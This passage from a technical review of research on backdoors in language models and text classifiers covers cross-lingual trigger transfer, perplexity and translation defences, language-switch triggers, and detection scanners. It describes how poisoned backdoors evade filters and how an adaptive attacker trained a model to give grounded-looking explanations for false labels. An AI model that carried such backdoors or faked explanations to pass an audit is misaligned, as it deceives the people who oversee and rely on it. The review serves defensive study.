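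A language's vulnerability might also depend on how well the classifier works in it. In Llama, German had the lowest clean accuracy and the highest average ASR from poison in other languages. Portuguese and Spanish came next on both measures, while English and Italian had the highest accuracy and the least transfer. A weak trigger may be enough to change the label when the model is less certain that a sentence is harmless. But the pattern is based on these five languages, fits Gemma less well and fails for Hindi, which had middling accuracy and almost no transfer.

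Beniwal and colleagues conclude that transfer does not depend on script, because "cf" and its spelling in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, gave similar averages. However, these averages obscure a large difference in Hindi, the only column in which the two sets of results for Gemma differ. At a poisoning rate of 3.3%, the average ASR in Hindi after poisoning one of the five European languages was 78.5% with "cf" and 0.4% with the Devanagari form. If these numbers are correct, changing the script almost eliminated transfer from these languages to Hindi.

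This could also explain why "Google" had so little effect in Hindi. One of the paper's example prompts writes "cf" in Devanagari in a Hindi sentence. If the team also wrote "Google" in Devanagari, the model received a different string, and the results are weak evidence about whether Hindi itself resists transfer.

In BLOOM, the translated trigger worked between Chinese and English despite the different scripts. The two findings are compatible because the model has learned to connect the meaning of "I like this topic" across languages, whereas "cf" and its Devanagari spelling share only a sound. A change of script should matter most for triggers without a meaning.

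Beniwal and colleagues also traced how information flows through the models on individual prompts, and reported that the main paths bypass the trigger. They take this as a sign that such backdoors are hard to detect. But a detection rate or false alarm rate cannot be calculated from a few traced prompts, so this result does not show how well an actual defence would perform.

### Model family and capability

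Both studies found more transfer in Gemma than in Llama. In the *TUBA* preprint, Gemma averaged 95% across the twelve languages for three of the four backdoors. Llama 3 averaged less than 12% for the hateful sentence and for refusals in English. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because He and colleagues counted only the English versions of these outputs, while Llama 3 tended to produce them in the user's language. Llama 3 still scored lower than Gemma when they counted both versions.

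Model families differ in training data, vocabulary and design, so comparing them does not show why backdoors transfer better in some than in others. He and colleagues suggest that the underlying factor is capability, and that a model that connects languages better also transfers backdoors better. Results within the BLOOM family fit this explanation, since the average ASR for refusals in the user's language was almost twice as high in the version with 7.1 billion parameters as in the one with 560 million. Li and colleagues found no transfer in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, which is also consistent with it.

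Comparisons between model families suggest that general ability and skill in many languages are not enough for a backdoor to transfer between languages. Llama 3 did better than Gemma on public benchmarks, as He and colleagues acknowledge, but showed less transfer. Aya, a model built for multilingual use, showed almost none in Beniwal and colleagues' experiments.

The best support for the capability account comes from OpenAI's models. He et al. fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on data in a single language, 20% of it poisoned, to refuse requests that contained the translated trigger. When the poisoned language was Chinese, the average ASR over twelve languages was 88.7% for GPT-3.5 and 99.7% for GPT-4o. When it was French, GPT-4o averaged 99.5%. The difference between the models was largest when the poisoned language was Thai, with an average ASR in the other languages of 3.7% for GPT-3.5 and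 95.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ASR stayed above 95% when they reworded the trigger sentence before translating it, which suggests that the backdoor had become tied to the sentence's meaning.

The average of 99% across 26 languages in the paper's abstract comes from a different test. He and colleagues kept the instruction and the trigger in the poisoned language, French or Chinese, and asked GPT-4o to answer in another language. The result shows that the backdoor can affect answers in many languages, but not that the model recognises the trigger in all of them.

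GPT-4o and BLOOM are difficult to compare because their training data differed. BLOOM's fine-tuning data included thousands of clean examples in every unpoisoned language, whereas GPT-4o's included no unpoisoned languages. Clean Spanish examples, for instance, could help a model learn to behave normally in Spanish. He et al. cannot separate the effect of this difference in training data from that of GPT-4o's greater ability. A company that fine-tunes a classifier on reviews in all its languages is closer to the BLOOM experiment, while one that trains on English alone and relies on the model to handle the other languages is closer to the GPT-4o experiment.

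## Defences tested outside English

If a classifier reads Hindi and Spanish film reviews as well as English ones, its defence has to work in all three languages. Most defences rely on a language model, a set of clean text or both, and these often suit English better than other languages. Only a few experiments have tested how this affects the defences. Some apply a defence to text poisoned in another language, while others use a change of language as the trigger.

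### A perplexity filter for Hindi

In *BhashaGuard*, Layek, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a training-data filter on Hindi classifiers. They fine-tuned three pre-trained models (XLM-RoBERTa, MuRIL and Indic-BERT) on three datasets: film reviews with three classes, comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and sentences with seven sentiment classes. The training sets contained between 1,750 and 5,600 texts, and the poisoning rate was 10%. One attack added an uncommon Hindi word to each poisoned text. The other added a short, ordinary sentence meaning "I bought last week".

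The filter works in four steps:

1. A language model calculates the perplexity of each text in a clean validation set.
2. The defender takes the 95th percentile of these values as the threshold.
3. The filter removes every training text whose perplexity is above the threshold.
4. The defender trains a new classifier on the remaining texts.

This filter scores and discards whole texts, whereas ONION scores and deletes single words. Layek and colleagues ran the filter with three scoring models. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over the nine combinations of classifier and dataset.

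| Trigger | No filter | GPT-2 | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon word | 53.1% | 31.4% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| Sentence | 62.3% | 41.6% | 36.5% | 26.3% |

The paper's abstract gives average reductions of 46.4% and 44.1%. These are relative to the original attack success rate and equal about 25 and 27 percentage points.

The result is surprising because the attack was designed to leave perplexity almost unchanged, so a filter that measures only perplexity should struggle to find the poisoned texts. A poisoned text entered the training set only if the trigger had raised its perplexity by no more than 2.5. The average increase was 0.57 for the word trigger and 1.16 for the sentence trigger.

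### How the splitting of words affects perplexity

The way language models split Hindi may partly explain this. A model processes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and perplexity is based on an average over those tokens. A vocabulary learned mainly from English has single tokens for common English words but for few Hindi words, so the model breaks Hindi words into pieces.

GPT-2 builds its tokens from bytes, the units in which computers store text. Each character of Devanagari, the Hindi script, takes three bytes. The first is always the same, and the second has only two possible values. GPT-2 can therefore split one letter into several tokens, some of which are easy to predict without knowing Hindi. Gemma-2B's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens has more room for whole Hindi words than LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000.

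Predictable fragments lower a text's perplexity even if its words are unfamiliar to the model. Suppose a Hindi sentence has ten words, each with a total log probability of −6, and an attacker adds a rare word with a log probability of −12:

| Tokens per word | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 696 | 293 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 0.10 |

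The added word is equally improbable in all three rows, but a limit of 2.5 would reject it in the first row and accept it in the other two. A small increase therefore does not prove that a trigger is inconspicuous. The increase must be compared with the normal variation between clean texts, which Layek and colleagues do not report.

The last column is also the suspicion score that ONION would give the added word. With a threshold of 10, chosen on English text, ONION would delete the word in the first row but miss it in the others. Missing it there would be a calibration failure, since a lower threshold might still catch it.

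A percentile threshold avoids some of this problem, because if every word splits into the same number of tokens, the texts keep the same order by perplexity and the filter removes the same ones. The problem returns when a training set contains several languages. Suppose English reviews have perplexities of around 60 and Hindi reviews, split into many short tokens, have perplexities of around 3. The top 5% will all be English, and the filter will never remove a poisoned Hindi review. If the model instead has tokens for whole Hindi words but has seen little Hindi, the Hindi reviews may have the highest perplexities and the filter may discard many clean ones.

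The company could set a separate threshold for each language. It could also measure log probability per character rather than per token, which would remove most of the effect of how words are split into tokens, but not the difference in how well the model predicts each language.

### Whether filtering explains the lower ASR

By a rough calculation, the Hindi filter should have had a small effect. In the example above, the rare word lowers the average log probability per word from −6 to −6.55. If this average has a standard deviation of 0.6 across clean texts, the filter would catch 23% of poisoned texts of ten words and 9% of those of 30 words. In a training set of 900 clean and 100 poisoned ten-word texts, it would remove 45 clean texts and 23 poisoned ones. The poisoning rate would fall from 10% to 8.3%, still far above the 1% that Dai and Chen needed for their sentence trigger.

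However, the Hindi backdoors were unusually weak for a poisoning rate of 10%. A classifier that has barely learned a trigger may lose it after a small change in the training data, so the true effect could be larger than calculated.

If the filter works by detecting higher perplexity, it should help most where the trigger raised perplexity most. In the paper's figures, the word trigger raised perplexity by 1.59 on the toxicity data and by only 0.03 on the film reviews, but filtering with GPT-2 reduced the average attack success rate by 40% and 43% respectively. The increase in perplexity therefore doesn't predict how much the filter helps.

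Other figures are also hard to explain. In eight of the 18 tests with GPT-2, filtering reduces the ASR to 68% of its original value, to the nearest percentage point. These eight tests cover all three datasets, all three classifiers and both triggers, and results from separate training runs would normally vary more. Before filtering, the two experiments in each of three pairs have the same ASR and clean accuracy to four decimal places, which may be due to copying errors.

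Layek and colleagues also leave out four things that a reader would need to interpret the results:

- **The detection rate.** The paper does not give the number of poisoned and clean texts that the filter removed. A control that removed the same number of texts at random would show how much of the change came from retraining alone.
- **Clean accuracy after filtering.** The filter removes about 5% of clean text by design, and more if the training text differs from the validation text.
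- **The baseline flip rate.** In one run on the seven-class data, Indic-BERT had a clean accuracy of only 54%, so ordinary errors may account for part of its ASR of 44%.
- **Repeated runs.** All the experiments used one random seed, and a weak backdoor may vary considerably from one run to the next.

The filter also needs clean validation text, although the paper describes a defender who has no independent clean dataset. A company could get this text by having people check a few hundred Hindi reviews.

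Gemma-2B produced a lower ASR than GPT-2 in all 18 tests, which suggests that the scoring model matters. The filter does not use the classifier, so these tests involve only six different filtered datasets for each scoring model, but the agreement is still notable. Better coverage of Hindi in Gemma's vocabulary could explain the difference. Vocabulary cannot be the only factor, because LLaMA-2 had a much smaller one and did best against the sentence trigger.

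### Defences for a backdoor that had spread across languages

*TUBA* (He et al.) tested four defences on BLOOM after poisoning its Spanish and Indonesian training data. The trigger was an ordinary sentence translated into the language of each instruction. BLOOM generated text rather than assigning labels, so the results apply to classifiers only indirectly.

Two of the defences, BEEAR and CleanGen, were not used in the earlier experiments. BEEAR searches for changes to a model's internal representations that cause unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave normally despite them. CleanGen compares each output token's probability in the suspect model with its probability in a reference model. If the suspect model's probability is much higher, CleanGen uses the reference model's output instead.

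| Defence | Average ASR, hateful sentence | Average ASR, refusal in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 74.7% |
| ONION | 51.9% | 63.0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| BEEAR | 54.7% | 53.0% |
| CleanGen | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The averages for ONION leave out Chinese. For the hateful sentence, the attack success rate without a defence was 58.8% in the other eleven languages, so ONION reduced it by 7 points rather than 10.

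He and colleagues ran ONION with mGPT, a multilingual language model, so ONION's weak results cannot be due to an English-only scoring model. The defence reduced the attack success rate for the hateful sentence from 95.0% to 73.5% in English and from 98.7% to 51.3% in French, but did not change it in Spanish, Portuguese, Russian or Indonesian. Differences in perplexity between languages could explain this pattern if one threshold was used for all of them. The trigger was also a fluent sentence, which ONION has trouble detecting even in English.

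The averages make the other defences hard to judge as well, because they include German, Japanese, Korean and Thai, where the hateful sentence had an ASR of 8% or less before any defence. In the other eight languages, the average ASR was 91% without a defence and 81% with either clean fine-tuning or BEEAR.

Results varied widely around that average. Clean fine-tuning, with 500 examples in each language, lowered the ASR from 92.3% to 58.8% in Chinese and from 95.0% to 74.8% in English. BEEAR lowered the ASR from 46.8% to 3.3% in Russian but had almost no effect in Chinese. In Spanish and Indonesian, the two poisoned languages, the ASR stayed at 100% with ONION, clean fine-tuning and BEEAR. A company that tested a repair only in English could conclude that the backdoor had weakened when it was still fully effective in a poisoned language.

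CleanGen's success depends on its reference model. For the main test, He and colleagues trained a clean copy of BLOOM as the reference. They then tried a reference model with its own backdoor, which used the same trigger but caused refusals. CleanGen still blocked the hateful sentence, but the combined system refused 60.8% of triggered instructions. They argue that a developer who already has a trustworthy model has little reason to use the suspect one. This objection is even stronger for a classifier, which outputs a single label, because CleanGen would in effect use the reference model's label whenever the two models strongly disagreed.

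ONION was the only one of the four defences that He and colleagues could apply to GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. With ONION applied, the average attack success rate for refusals was still 89.3% when the poisoned language was French and 82.9% when it was Chinese.

### Triggers made of language itself

An attacker can also use the choice of language as the trigger, so the text contains no suspicious word or sentence for a filter to find.

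In *CL-Attack* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the trigger is a fixed order of languages across the parts of a text, such as Chinese, English and German. In the baseline attack in *BadLingual* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the trigger is the language of the whole text. The attack named BadLingual is a more elaborate version for chat models, and the classification results concern only the baseline. Lackner (2026) studied code-switching, the use of two languages within a sentence or conversation, in the Vienna master's thesis *CS-Backdoor Attack*. The trigger in the defence tests was a switch to German for the first three words of an English sentence.

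All three studies used a poisoning rate of 5%. The table gives the ASR in their classification experiments. In the Amazon data, the classifier predicts one of five ratings from a product review.

| Study | Trigger | Data | Model | No defence | ONION | Clean fine-tuning | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Order of languages | SST-2 | Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 35.5% |
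| | | Amazon | Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 86.0% | 34.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | German text | SST-2 | mBERT | 99.6% | 93.4% | not tested | not tested |
| | French text | SST-2 | mBERT | 99.4% | 94.3% | not tested | not tested |
| | Italian text | SST-2 | mBERT | 99.1% | 86.7% | not tested | not tested |
| | German text | AG News | mBERT | 99.7% | 98.4% | not tested | not tested |
| | French text | AG News | mBERT | 98.9% | 97.8% | not tested | not tested |
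| | Italian text | AG News | mBERT | 98.0% | 94.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Lackner | Three German words | SST-2 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 98.8% | 95.4% | 43.4% | not tested |
| | | SST-2 | Gemma 3 4B | 99.2% | 92.2% | 33.2% | not tested |
| | | SST-2 | Llama 3 8B | 97.4% | 83.4% | 34.0% | not tested |

ONION failed in all three studies, as one would expect, because deleting a word from a German review doesn't change its language. But the experiments are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Zheng and colleagues changed ONION to delete the most improbable sentence instead of a word, and to delete nothing from texts with only one sentence. Many SST-2 texts are single sentences or fragments, so ONION may have left them unchanged.

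Wang and colleagues also tested ONION against an attack that inserts a conspicuous string, which ONION should handle well. The ASR fell only from 100% to 93.7% on SST-2 and to 88.7% on AG News. ONION did better against an inserted sentence, with the ASR falling from 99.9% to 64.2% on SST-2 and from 100% to 77.5% on AG News. ONION's formula predicts the opposite, so its failure against language triggers may partly reflect how Wang and colleagues set it up. ONION also reduced clean accuracy in English by about 3 points for the models with language triggers.

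Lackner compared two scoring models for ONION, the multilingual XGLM and GPT-2. GPT-2 left a slightly higher attack success rate than XGLM on all three classifiers, although it might be expected to find German words in an English sentence more easily. Perhaps ONION deleted only one or two of the three German trigger words and the rest still activated the backdoor.

Applying ONION to the training data as well lowered the ASR to 82–85% with XGLM. Qwen's clean accuracy then fell to 52.8%, mostly because the model gave an invalid label for 46.8% of the clean sentences, often "good" instead of "positive". If the model did the same for triggered sentences, the scoring would have counted some successful attacks as failures.

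### Clean fine-tuning on sentiment and question answering

Clean fine-tuning worked much better in Lackner's thesis than in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, although both included Llama 3 8B and SST-2. Lackner used 4,000 new clean sentences, as many as in the poisoned training set. The triggers may also explain part of the difference. The thesis's triggered sentences are in ordinary English after the first three words, so clean English training could strengthen the classifier's response to the words that carry the sentiment. That training would help less with a text that is mostly Chinese and German.

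Some of the code-switching backdoor almost certainly remained after clean fine-tuning. The three models then misclassified between 6% and 9% of clean sentences. Even if every error were a negative sentence labelled positive, the baseline flip rate on a balanced test set would be at most 19%, well below the ASR of 33% to 43%. Switching three words to German might cause a few more errors, which testing a clean model on the same sentences would reveal.

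Lackner also tested the defences on question answering in English and German, using a backdoor that made the model answer "42". The F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Defence | ASR, Gemma 3 4B | F1, Gemma 3 4B | ASR, Llama 3 8B | F1, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 0.65 | 97.6% | 0.65 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 9.4% | 0.84 | 6.0% | 0.83 |
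| ONION | 52.0% | 0.32 | 55.4% | 0.35 |
| Translation into English | 13.6% | 0.40 | 21.0% | 0.40 |
| Translation into German | 14.8% | 0.41 | 30.8% | 0.40 |

Clean fine-tuning was the only defence that removed most of the backdoor without making the answers worse. ONION and translation lowered the attack success rate but made the model much less useful.

The lower attack success rate on question answering doesn't prove that the backdoor was easier to remove there. An error-prone sentiment classifier will often give the target label by accident because it has only two labels, while an equally error-prone question-answering model will rarely answer "42" by accident.

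### What translation removes and what it costs

TranslateDefense, from Zheng and colleagues, uses a translation program to convert a text that mixes several languages into one of them. The defender applies it to the training data and later to the inputs. In their classification tests, it reduced the attack success rate from 100% to about 35%, the best result in the comparison.

The remaining 35% has several possible causes. Translation removes the pattern of languages from a poisoned example but does not correct its false label. In these experiments, all clean texts were in one language, so TranslateDefense translated only the poisoned ones. If the translated examples kept their false labels, the classifier could learn to associate signs of machine translation with the target class. The defence would then add those signs to triggered inputs when it translated them. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge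 that differences between translated and original text could act as a trigger.

Ordinary errors may also contribute. The paper lists an ASR of 0% for every unpoisoned model, although the one for SST-2 misclassified 5.5% of clean sentences. The baseline flip rate could be exactly zero only if all of those errors were target-class sentences given the other label. Testing a clean model on the translated inputs would give a proper baseline.

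With TranslateDefense, the reported results on clean test texts worsened only slightly. Accuracy on SST-2 fell from 94.5% to 93.5%, and the average error on Amazon ratings rose from 0.475 to 0.485. These figures reflect the effect of training on a changed dataset but not the damage that translation does to a clean input, because TranslateDefense does not alter text in a single language and so never translated the clean test texts.

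Lackner translated all the training and test data, and F1 fell from about 0.65 to 0.40. Translation would probably harm a classifier less, because F1 drops when a correct answer is worded differently after translation, whereas a review can lose some of its wording and still receive the correct label. In the round-trip translation experiments on English classifiers, accuracy fell by between almost nothing and 10 points.

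Translating every training example, clean or not, would stop translation from marking the poisoned ones, but it would cost more and expose every customer's text to translation errors. Lackner points out that the training data would also lose their linguistic variety.

Wang and colleagues discuss translating all inputs into English as a defence against language triggers but do not test it. They consider it impractical for chat models because translation can lose meaning and prevent a model from using language-specific knowledge. This objection is weaker for a film-review classifier, because the translation only has to preserve the reviewer's opinion.

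The company has an easier check when the trigger is a whole language. If German activates the backdoor and the target label is positive, the classifier will label nearly all German reviews positive, including negative ones. Testing it on a small set of labelled German reviews would reveal this. Wang and colleagues measured clean accuracy only in English, where the backdoored mBERT models stayed within about a percentage point of the unpoisoned one.

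The result may also not carry over to a company with multilingual training data. SST-2 and AG News are English datasets, so the only German examples in training were the poisoned ones, all with the target label. Correctly labelled German reviews would contradict the rule that German means positive, so the classifier might not learn that rule as easily.

### People who mix languages

Lackner describes code-switching as common among bilinguals, in speech and in writing that resembles speech, and Layek and colleagues note that Hindi speakers often mix in English online. None of these studies measured a defence's false alarm rate on code-switched text. Zheng and colleagues used clean texts that were each in one language, and Lackner tested clean accuracy on ordinary English and German data.

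Text that mixes languages can cause the same problem for ONION as typing errors do. In the review "the acting was fine pero el final es malísimo" (the Spanish means "but the ending is terrible"), an English scoring model could lead ONION to delete "malísimo", the word that makes the review negative. A perplexity filter for training data could discard the whole review, leaving the classifier with fewer examples of how bilingual customers write.

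An overall false alarm rate can hide a much higher rate on reviews that mix languages. Suppose 20% of a company's clean reviews mix languages, and its filter flags any review that scores above the 95th percentile of all clean reviews. If all the clean reviews above that threshold mix languages, the overall false alarm rate is the intended 5%, but the filter flags a quarter of the clean mixed-language reviews and none of the other clean ones. Resetting this single threshold would not correct the imbalance.

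The company could set a separate threshold for mixed-language reviews, but it would first have to recognise them, which can be difficult. In the thesis, some of the triggered sentences that failed to activate the backdoor began with a director's name followed by "film" or "team". German and English share these words, so translating the first three words had changed almost nothing.

Bilingual customers may activate a backdoor by accident, and the risk depends on how specific the trigger is. When Zheng and colleagues replaced one of the languages in their trigger or changed the order of the languages, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 0%, so few ordinary texts would match the trigger. Lackner trained backdoors that responded to a single German word at a random position, a pattern that many ordinary mixed-language sentences would fit. These backdoors had an ASR of 92% in Qwen, 48% in Gemma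 and 64% in Llama.

The company could measure most of these effects with a few hundred clean mixed-language reviews labelled by bilingual readers. Running each filter on these reviews would give its false alarm rate for this group. Classifying them before and after translation would show how many correct labels the classifier loses when the text is translated. If it labels an unusual number of negative reviews as positive before translation, it may have a backdoor triggered by language mixing. Comparing that number with a clean classifier's result would help to distinguish a backdoor from ordinary difficulty with mixed text.

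## Benchmarks and scans of publicly released models

Experiments on backdoor defences tend to reuse a small set of datasets, triggers and training settings. A defence that does well in them may still fail on a model downloaded from the internet, because a real attacker can choose other settings and the user's text differs from the datasets.

### OpenBackdoor and the usual test setup

Much of the common setup comes from OpenBackdoor, an open-source toolkit released in 2022 alongside the paper *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*. It covers sentiment, topic, toxicity and spam classification. Its attacks insert words or sentences, or change a text's syntax. Its defences include CUBE, which filters training data by clustering the examples.

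The OpenBackdoor paper criticised earlier evaluations for ignoring the difference between an attacker who releases poisoned data and one who releases a poisoned model, and for measuring only whether the trigger changed the prediction. OpenBackdoor therefore also measures how many grammatical errors a trigger adds, how much it raises perplexity and how similar the altered text is to the original. The similarity score helps with one of the problems Shen and colleagues found in style attacks, where rewriting had changed the meaning of some sentences.

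OpenBackdoor's developers also objected to experiments in which the user fine-tunes a poisoned model on the same dataset the attacker used. Researchers who build on the toolkit still mostly stay within one dataset. They poison a model on SST-2, set the defence's threshold on clean SST-2 sentences and test it on other SST-2 sentences, all in English. BackdoorMBTI, a later toolkit, added noise to the training data but kept the rest of this design. A high score in such a test is mainly evidence of how well a defence works on familiar English text.

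### Backdoors trained more or less intensively

An attacker can also depart from the usual setup without touching the text. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan and colleagues used OpenBackdoor to poison RoBERTa on SST-2 and on hate speech posts, and varied only how hard the model trained on the poisoned data:

| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | When training stops |
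|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | Once the ASR reaches 70% |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | Once the ASR reaches 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 epochs |

They then ran three detectors that examine a whole model and decide whether it has a backdoor. PICCOLO and DBS try to reconstruct the trigger. They search for a string that, when added to clean texts of other classes, makes this loss as small as possible:

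loss = average of −log p(target label | text + string)

A string with a low loss and a high attack success rate suggests a backdoor. The third detector, a meta classifier, needs no text to examine a model. It summarises each layer's weights by their minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation, and compares these with the same statistics from models known to be clean or backdoored.

The table gives the share of backdoored models that each detector caught, averaged over word, sentence and syntactic triggers.

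| Data | Detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | DBS | 90% | 57% | 43% |
| Hate speech | PICCOLO | 62% | 40% | 53% |
| Hate speech | Meta classifier | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| SST-2 | DBS | 60% | 37% | 24% |
| SST-2 | PICCOLO | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| SST-2 | Meta classifier | 50% | 73% | 33% |

Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector, though not in the same 12. Most individual results are multiples of five, which suggests about 20 models per test, so a gap of five or ten points may be a difference of only one or two models. The larger gaps are much too big to be explained this way. Yan and colleagues report a similar trend for three other models, including Llama 3.2 1B.

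Conservative and aggressive training defeat a trigger search in different ways. After conservative training, the search can still reach the true trigger, but the loss there is too high for the detector to flag it, which resembles a calibration failure. After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but not to similar strings, so the gradients are almost useless for guiding the search. This is closer to a signal failure. In a case study with the sentence trigger, the loss at the true trigger was about 0.6 after moderate training and 5.0 after conservative training. The scale of these losses is odd, because an average loss of 5.0 would normally mean a target probability below 1% on a typical text, yet the conservative sentence backdoors had an ASR of at least 74%.

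A shift in the weights explains the meta classifier's result. The classifier had learned from 100 models trained with ordinary settings, and training the new models for 200 epochs at a high learning rate moved their weight statistics far from those of the 100 models.

Backdoored models with the same ASR can differ in how often a defence detects them. For the syntactic trigger on SST-2, ASR was 75% at all three training intensities according to the paper's 2024 version, but DBS caught 25%, 30% and 0% of the models. Matching on ASR alone may therefore not be enough when comparing a defence before and after a change of domain. Fine-tuning on new text can weaken a backdoor without lowering its ASR much, and a trigger search may then miss it for the same reason that it misses a conservatively trained one. This last point is an inference, because the experiments did not include fine-tuning on a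 second domain.

The dataset also made a large difference. Yan and colleagues found that PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models among 140 sentiment models from the TrojAI competition, a standard benchmark, but only 2% of the backdoored models among their own moderately trained SST-2 models. They used PICCOLO as released, so the test resembles setting a threshold on one collection of models and applying it to another, although the models and triggers also differed.

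### An audit of the classifier's explanations

Liu and Zou's August 2026 study tests a filter for individual inputs. The classifier is a language model, and the defender can only send it text and read its answers. For each input, the defender asks for a label and a one-sentence summary, then calculates a score that Liu and Zou call Groundedness Drift:

drift = 1 − max(word overlap, clause similarity)

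Word overlap is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the input. Clause similarity compares the summary with each clause of the input, giving more weight to distinctive words, and takes the closest match.

For the negative review "the acting was fine but the plot was terrible", the summary "terrible plot, fine acting" has a drift of 0 because every content word comes from the review. If a trigger forces the label "positive" and the model adds the summary "an enjoyable, uplifting story", the drift is 1 because no content word matches the review. Ordinary poisoning teaches the model a false label but not a summary that fits it, so the mismatch reveals the trigger.

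Liu and Zou poisoned Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on five English datasets at a poisoning rate of 10%. They used four attacks, two that inserted rare words and two that inserted sentences. Before filtering, the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 98.7% in every Qwen experiment. The table shows the ASR that remained in Qwen when each filter was allowed to flag at most 5% of clean inputs. Each range covers the four attacks.

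| Data | Groundedness Drift | ONION |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film sentences) | 0% to 0.7% | 49.0% to 100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 0% to 0.6% | 67.2% to 99.3% |
| TREC (types of question) | 0% | 5.7% to 100% |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 1.3% to 1.9% | 67.7% to 98.2% |
| AG News (news topics) | 1.2% to 50.3% | 26.1% to 98.6% |

The 50.3% comes from an attack whose trigger is a fluent sentence about buying something from a store with friends. The same attack left an attack success rate of 1.0% in Mistral, so the failure seems to depend on how the model writes its summaries.

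Some of the competing filters did badly because of how the cutoff was applied. BBCaL, which edits the input and checks whether the label stays the same, gives many texts the same score. The comparison flagged only scores strictly above the cutoff, so BBCaL often flagged no clean text and almost no triggered text. Its AUC on SST-2, which doesn't depend on the cutoff, was also poor, between 0.24 and 0.57 for Qwen. Where the AUC was below 0.5, reversing the score would have worked better.

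The threshold and the test text came from the same task, so the study does not test domain shift. The formula suggests that differences in wording would cause problems, because Groundedness Drift compares words rather than meanings. A fair summary such as "weak script despite competent performances" would also have a word overlap of 0. If a customer writes "terible" and the model's summary corrects the spelling, the words no longer match. The problem could be worse in other languages. If the model summarises Spanish reviews in English, nearly every clean review will have a drift close to 1, so triggered reviews can hardly score higher. No threshold would fix that, but asking for the summary in the language of the review might.

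### What happened when the attacker adapted

In a separate experiment on AG News, Liu and Zou assumed an attacker who knew about the audit. This attacker trained Qwen to give both the false label and an explanation that used words from the input.

Groundedness Drift then had an AUC between 0.37 and 0.57, which is about chance. At a 10% false alarm rate, the remaining attack success rate (ASR) averaged 80% over the four attacks. Flagging 10% of all inputs at random would have left an ASR of about 90%.

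Liu and Zou's second method, Unsupported Groundedness, runs further checks on inputs that pass the first. The model quotes up to two passages as evidence. It then classifies the quotations alone, the text without them, and up to five separate parts of the text. If a trigger sentence decides the label of a whole article about football, the model should still label most parts of the article "sports".

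| False alarm rate | Average ASR left by Groundedness Drift | Average ASR left by Unsupported Groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 55% |
| 20% | 67% | 46% |

This recovers part of the signal, but about half of the attacks still succeed. The extra checks also take a lot of computation, with roughly nine or ten calls to the model for each clean article. When Liu and Zou counted only triggered inputs with valid quotations, the remaining ASR was still between 50% and 68%, so invalid quotations do not explain the failures. A valid quotation may contain the trigger sentence, and the backdoored model judges the evidence.

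The adaptive test used only one model and one dataset, the combination on which the audit had already done worst. Results on film reviews might be better, but I don't expect them to return to nearly zero, because the attacker has removed the mismatch that the first method measures.

### Why comparisons across domains need a fixed false alarm rate

A filter can catch more triggers in a new domain just because it flags more text of every kind there. Resetting the threshold in each domain so that the filter flags 5% of clean text shows how many triggers it catches for the same amount of human checking. Any remaining difference comes from the signal rather than the threshold.

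AUC can be used to compare defences, but it averages over all false alarm rates, including those no company would accept. In Liu and Zou's comparison, ONION had an AUC of 0.89 against the rare-word trigger on SST-2, but 49% of the attacks still succeeded at a false alarm rate of 5%.

Reporting results at a fixed false alarm rate can hide a calibration failure, because the researcher has already reset the threshold for the new text. A study of domain shift should also report the false alarm rate on the new text at the old threshold, since this is the rate a company will see when it first changes domain. The share of triggers caught after resetting the threshold is still needed to judge whether collecting clean text from the new domain is worth the effort.

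Liu and Zou give two accounts of how they set the cutoffs. In the main text, they say they based the cutoff for their own method on 256 separate clean examples, but in the appendix they say they based the cutoffs for every detector in the comparison on the clean test texts. If the appendix is right, the false alarm rates in that comparison could not exceed 5%, so they are not evidence that the cutoff works on new text. In a smaller test that did use the 256 examples, the false alarm rate reached 7%.

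The number of clean examples matters more when each predicted label has its own threshold, as in this audit. With 256 examples divided evenly among the four AG News topics, only about three texts per topic lie above the 95th percentile, so one unusual article can noticeably move that topic's threshold.

### How CLIBE scans a model

All of these results come from backdoors that researchers planted. CLIBE is a scanner whose developers also ran it on public models. They designed it to detect dynamic backdoors, whose triggers are abstract features such as style. Sentences with such a trigger need not share any words, so searching for a trigger string would not reveal the backdoor.

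CLIBE searches for a change to the model instead:

1. The defender picks a possible target label and a few clean reference texts that belong to other classes.
2. CLIBE makes small changes to the weights in the model's attention layers until the model gives those texts the chosen label.
3. It tests whether the same changes also push other clean texts towards that label.
4. If they do so unusually well, CLIBE flags the model.

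In a backdoored model, the hidden feature can lead many different texts to the target label. A small change to the weights can imitate the trigger, and its effect then spreads to texts that CLIBE did not use to find the change. In a clean model, the change has to overcome the meaning of each reference text, so it should carry over less well. For example, a model is suspect if a change found with ten negative film reviews turns 90% of other negative reviews positive. A change that turns only 30% of them positive is probably specific to the ten reviews used to find it.

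CLIBE needs no triggered text, but it does need clean text that suits the classifier's task, so domain shift could cause problems. If a company scans a downloaded film-review classifier with its own reviews of kitchen products, the model may already label many of the negative ones positive. A small change could then push the rest over the boundary, and a clean model might look backdoored. A threshold based on film-review classifiers and film reviews would not account for this.

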